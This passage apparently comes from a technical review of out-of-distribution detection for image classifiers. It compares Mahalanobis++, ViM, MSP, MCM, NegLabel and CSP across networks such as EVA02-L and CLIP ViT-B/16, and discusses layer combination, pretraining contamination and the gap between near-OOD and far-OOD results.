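The table shows the average ID-positive FPR95 on the five OpenOOD test sets. The last three networks had pretraining beyond ImageNet-1K.

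| Network | Accuracy | MSP | ViM | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 80.9% | 72.0% | 53.1% | 49.5% | 52.0% |
| ResNet-50, contrastive training | 78.7% | 54.0% | 72.0% | 95.5% | 44.5% |
| SwinV2-B | 87.1% | 43.4% | 35.7% | 41.6% | 26.7% |
| ConvNeXtV2-L | 88.2% | 35.0% | 28.7% | 27.8% | 18.8% |
| EVA02-L | 90.1% | 27.0% | 18.0% | 19.7% | 17.7% |
| Average of 44 networks | 84.4% | 52.7% | 41.9% | 42.5% | 34.9% |

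The lowest average, 17.7 percent, came from EVA02-L, a large transformer. Picking the best of 44 networks by its test result can make a method look better than it is. The risk is small here because EVA02-L is also the most accurate classifier of the 44, so choosing by accuracy, without looking at any outliers, would have led to the same network.

Most of the improvement over the first ResNet-50 comes from changing the network. With MSP, switching to EVA02-L lowers the FPR95 from 72.0 to 27.0 percent. Replacing MSP with Mahalanobis++ on EVA02-L lowers it by another 9.3 points, and ViM does almost as well.

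Mahalanobis++ improved on the ordinary Mahalanobis score for 41 of the 44 networks. Two of the exceptions were transformers trained with augreg, a tuned combination of data augmentation and regularisation. Their feature lengths already varied little, so scaling had nothing to fix. For another transformer, which started from the same pretrained weights but used different fine-tuning settings, Mahalanobis++ reduced FPR95 from 54.2 to 38.2 percent. This shows how much fine-tuning alone can change a network's features.

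Müller and Hein also tested eight networks on CIFAR-100. The best of them had an average FPR95 of 18.6 percent with Mahalanobis++, close to EVA02-L's 17.7 percent on ImageNet. The test sets differ, but ImageNet no longer looks clearly harder than CIFAR-100 for networks this strong.

### Information in the earlier layers

Mahalanobis++ uses only the features just before the logits. In *Mysteries of the Deep*, Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025) tested whether earlier layers contain additional information. They applied the network's final classification step to each layer's output, which gave a top probability for every layer without further training.

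The last layer usually gave the best results of any single layer. Averaging the scores of several layers could still improve detection, because different layers made different mistakes. The improvement was largest for CLIP, while results for supervised transformers hardly changed. In the supervised networks, the earlier layers gave nearly uniform predictions and so contributed little to the average.

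The early layers of supervised networks may still contain useful information. Their features never had to work with the final classification step, so that step may be a poor way to read them. Measuring distances within each layer might give a different result.

### Comparing images with class names

CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text, trained together so that an image's vector points in nearly the same direction as its caption's. It can classify images without any labelled ID images: each class name is put into a sentence such as "a photo of a daisy", and the image is assigned to the class whose sentence vector is closest to its own.

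Let $s_k(x)$ be the cosine similarity between image $x$ and the sentence for class $k$. Maximum concept matching (MCM), which Ming, Cai and colleagues introduced in 2022, applies a softmax to these similarities:

$$S_{\text{MCM}}(x) = -\max_k \frac{e^{s_k(x)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{s_j(x)/\tau}}.$$

This is MSP with similarities in place of logits. The temperature $\tau$ matters because CLIP's similarities are close together. With similarities of 0.30 and 0.25, the first class is 1.05 times as probable as the second if $\tau$ is 1, but 148 times as probable if $\tau$ is 0.01. At a low temperature, the best-matching class gets nearly all the probability even if it matches badly. Meza De la Jara and colleagues found that their version of MCM worked about equally well at temperatures from 0.25 to 2 and much worse below 0.25.

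On the MOS suite, MCM with CLIP's ViT-B/16 had an average ID-positive FPR95 of 42.27 percent. GL-MCM, which also uses local image features, had 35.25 percent. MSP did far worse on the ResNets of Huang and Li and of Shen and colleagues, accepting more than 75 percent of the same kinds of outliers.

Meza De la Jara and colleagues extend MCM to several layers. They average the MCM scores within each combination of up to five layers that includes the last, and choose the combination for which the histogram of these averages on unlabelled ID images has the lowest entropy. This uses no outliers and took about 50 seconds.

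Low entropy means that ID images get similar scores, which is useful only if outliers get different ones. A score that was the same for every image would have zero entropy but could not detect outliers. The selection rule is therefore not guaranteed to work, though it worked better than the alternatives that Meza De la Jara and colleagues tried.

With ViT-B/16, combining layers reduced the average FPR95 from 42.27 to 30.70 percent. FPR95 fell from 57.34 to 25.51 percent on Textures but rose from 37.41 to 45.58 percent on SUN. Meza De la Jara and colleagues say that early layers help most with scenes because they retain information about layout and background. This explanation is doubtful because SUN is a scene dataset, and their own ViT-B/16 results got worse on it.

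### Unrelated words as outliers

Like an ordinary softmax, MCM is limited to comparing an image with known classes. NegLabel, which Jiang and colleagues introduced in 2024, adds a large set of unrelated words from WordNet, chosen for having text vectors far from those of the class names.

If $n_m(x)$ is the similarity between the image and unrelated word $m$, the basic score is

$$S_{\text{NegLabel}}(x) = -\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{s_k(x)/\tau}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{s_k(x)/\tau} + \sum_{m=1}^{M} e^{n_m(x)/\tau}}.$$

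The fraction is the known classes' combined share of the probability. Suppose the known classes are "daisy" and "bee", an image has similarities of 0.25 and 0.20 to them, and $\tau$ is 0.01. With only these two names, "daisy" gets more than 99 percent of the probability. Adding one unrelated word with a similarity of 0.28 reduces the known classes' combined share to about 5 percent, so the detector can flag the image.

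The unrelated words serve as auxiliary outliers. The fraction has the same form as $q(x)$, the quantity that outlier exposure ideally estimates, with known names as evidence for ID and unrelated words as evidence for OOD. But NegLabel does not train the network on the unrelated words. CLIP has already learned how words relate to images, so adding an outlier concept only requires computing one more text vector.

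Words also avoid a common weakness of outlier images, which is that a network can learn to recognise them by style alone. A word has no image style, so a match with it is more likely to reflect what the image shows.

The choice of outliers still matters. NegLabel selects words far from the known classes, which should work well for scenes but less well for a species that closely resembles a known one. A closer word would help with that species but could also match ID images, causing them to be rejected. The same trade-off arose when DAL moved its auxiliary outliers closer to the ID data.

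Meza De la Jara and colleagues report an FPR95 of 25.40 percent for NegLabel with ViT-B/16 and 17.51 percent for CSP, a 2024 successor. CSP adds phrases pairing an adjective with a broad category, such as "white creature". Each phrase can match many different objects, including some that a list of specific nouns might miss. Combining layers lowered these FPR95 figures to 23.79 and 15.52 percent. Cao and colleagues asked a language model to suggest outlier concepts and explicitly described this as outlier exposure.

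### Detectors that adapt during the test

The versions of NegLabel and CSP above use the same words for every test image, but other successors adapt as test images arrive. *AdaNeg* (2024) stores the features of images that look like outliers and uses them alongside the unrelated words. *OODD* (2025) continually updates a dictionary of features from likely outliers.

Such methods can adapt to the outliers a system encounters, which is an advantage in practice. But they should be ranked separately, because a detector that has processed thousands of SUN photographs can use them to help classify the next one, while a fixed detector can't. Their results may also depend on the order of the images and the share of outliers among them. If only one image in a thousand is an outlier, the stored examples may be mostly unusual ID images. A standard benchmark would not reveal this problem because it includes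 thousands of outliers.

### Test classes in the pretraining data

Large pretrained networks may have low error rates partly because their pretraining data included the test classes. This is a concern on SSB-hard for networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K, and CLIP's web images probably include most common plants, scenes and textures.

NegLabel's word list may also include the names of test classes. The list comes from WordNet, which supplied ImageNet's class names and also contains scene words such as "forest" and "iceberg", both categories in the MOS suite. If the detector compares a photograph of an iceberg with the word "iceberg", the task is close to ordinary classification.

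Müller and Hein's results for four base-size networks with and without ImageNet-21K pretraining allow a partial check on its effect. If the improvement came mainly from exposure to the test classes, it should be larger on SSB-hard, whose classes all come from ImageNet-21K, than on NINCO, where only some do. The table shows the ID-positive FPR95 of Mahalanobis++. The SSB-hard figures for networks without the extra pretraining, and for ConvNeXt-B with it, are calculated from the published near-OOD averages.

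| Network | NINCO, without | NINCO, with | SSB-hard, without | SSB-hard, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 50.5% | 28.8% | 67.7% | 54.6% |
| ConvNeXtV2-B | 44.7% | 22.4% | 65.3% | 46.9% |
| DeiT3-B | 57.2% | 38.8% | 72.4% | 62.8% |
| SwinV2-B | 52.2% | 31.3% | 67.0% | 62.0% |

Pretraining reduced FPR95 by an average of 20.8 points on NINCO and 11.5 points on SSB-hard. Some of this difference arises because SSB-hard includes images of known classes. If 41.6 percent of SSB-hard images are in-distribution and pretraining doesn't change how often they are accepted, the overall drop of 11.5 points means a drop of about 20 points on the true outliers, almost the same as on NINCO.

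This is fairly good evidence that exposure to the exact test classes isn't the main source of the improvement. It agrees with Bitterwolf and colleagues' earlier finding that pretraining helped about equally with NINCO classes inside and outside ImageNet-21K. Learning to tell thousands of classes apart probably gives the network more detailed features, which help with unfamiliar classes too. The check is not conclusive, because the paired networks may have differed in other training details.

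A comparable check isn't possible for CLIP, because its captions do not assign images to a fixed list of classes. Whether the exposure is a problem also depends on the application. A service that sorts everyday photographs can benefit from a model that has seen most everyday subjects. For a factory that needs to detect a new kind of defect, a good result on plants and scenes is much weaker evidence that the model will work, since the defect may not resemble anything on the web.

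### The gap between far-OOD and near-OOD

The best averages hide large differences between test sets. With Mahalanobis++, SwinV2-B accepted 1.6 percent of the iNaturalist plants but 62.0 percent of the SSB-hard images. EVA02-L had an FPR95 of 10.3 percent on far-OOD data and 28.7 percent on near-OOD data. Its overall average of 17.7 percent is closer to the far-OOD figure because three of the five OpenOOD test sets are far-OOD.

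For CLIP, the gap is much larger. MCM accepted 79.69 percent of NINCO and 90.47 percent of SSB-hard, with an average AUROC of 68.12 percent. Combining layers reduced the acceptance rates to 66.74 and 82.80 percent and raised the average AUROC to 75.71 percent, still slightly below the 76.02 percent that plain MSP achieved on OpenOOD's ResNet-50. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that CLIP without fine-tuning was substantially better than a supervised network of the same size on far-OOD images but had no clear advantage on near-OOD images.

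One reason may be that CLIP learns from captions, which often name an animal without giving its exact species. ImageNet-1K requires finer distinctions, and a classifier trained on its labels has learned many of them. The averages for NegLabel and CSP come from the MOS suite, so they reveal little about how well these methods handle similar classes.

Known classes in SSB-hard account for part of the gap. Even a perfect detector would be expected to have an ID-positive FPR95 of about 39.5 percent on this set. EVA02-L's published averages imply that it accepted 38.8 percent of the images, so its result may already be close to the best measurable. EVA02-L still accepted 18.6 percent of the NINCO images, which are clean, and ConvNeXtV2-L accepted 18.4 percent.

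*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026), a newer benchmark, takes its outliers from ImageNet-1K's own validation set, so they should differ little from ID images in style. Across 21 post-hoc detectors and eight supervised models, the lowest FPR95 was 64.4 percent. For each model, this benchmark was harder than any other OOD dataset in the comparison, by 7.1 to 18.2 points.

*Fi-ImageNet-1k* also evaluates cleaned samples of 11 popular OOD datasets. Removing images of known classes lowered the average FPR95 from 22.6 to 12.2 percent. The strongest detectors therefore do well on most older test sets after cleaning, but still accept most of the outliers from ImageNet itself.

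The ranking of methods on the new benchmark supports Müller and Hein's conclusions. For every network, a score from the Mahalanobis family was the best or within 2.3 points of it. Scores that reshape activations or weights were the weakest group, although ASH and ReAct had led OpenOOD's ImageNet-1K table for the standard ResNet-50.

### Leading results side by side

Results in the table are directly comparable only if they use the same test and metric, and even then the networks differ in size and pretraining. ID images are the positive class for all FPR95 values. Where two numbers appear, the first is the near-OOD result and the second is the far-OOD result. "Outliers used" refers only to the detection method, not to the network's pretraining.

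| Test and metric | Method | Network | Outliers used | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenOOD, AUROC | MSP | ResNet-50 | None | 76.02% / 85.23% |
| OpenOOD, AUROC | ASH | ResNet-50 | Validation images for tuning | 78.17% / 95.74% |
| OpenOOD, AUROC | ASH | ResNet-50 with AugMix | Validation images for tuning | 82.16% / 96.05% |
| OpenOOD, FPR95 | MSP | EVA02-L | None | 38.3% / 19.5% |
| OpenOOD, FPR95 | ViM | EVA02-L | None | 28.1% / 11.2% |
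| OpenOOD, FPR95 | Mahalanobis++ | EVA02-L | None | 28.7% / 10.3% |
| MOS suite, FPR95 | RecOE | ResNet-50 | Training images from ImageNet-21K-P | 36.32% |
| MOS suite, FPR95 | MCM | CLIP ViT-B/16 | None | 42.27% |
| MOS suite, FPR95 | MCM with several layers | CLIP ViT-B/16 | None | 30.70% |
| MOS suite, FPR95 | NegLabel | CLIP ViT-B/16 | Unrelated words | 25.40% |
| MOS suite, FPR95 | CSP | CLIP ViT-B/16 | Unrelated words and phrases | 17.51% |
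| MOS suite, FPR95 | CSP with several layers | CLIP ViT-B/16 | Unrelated words and phrases | 15.52% |
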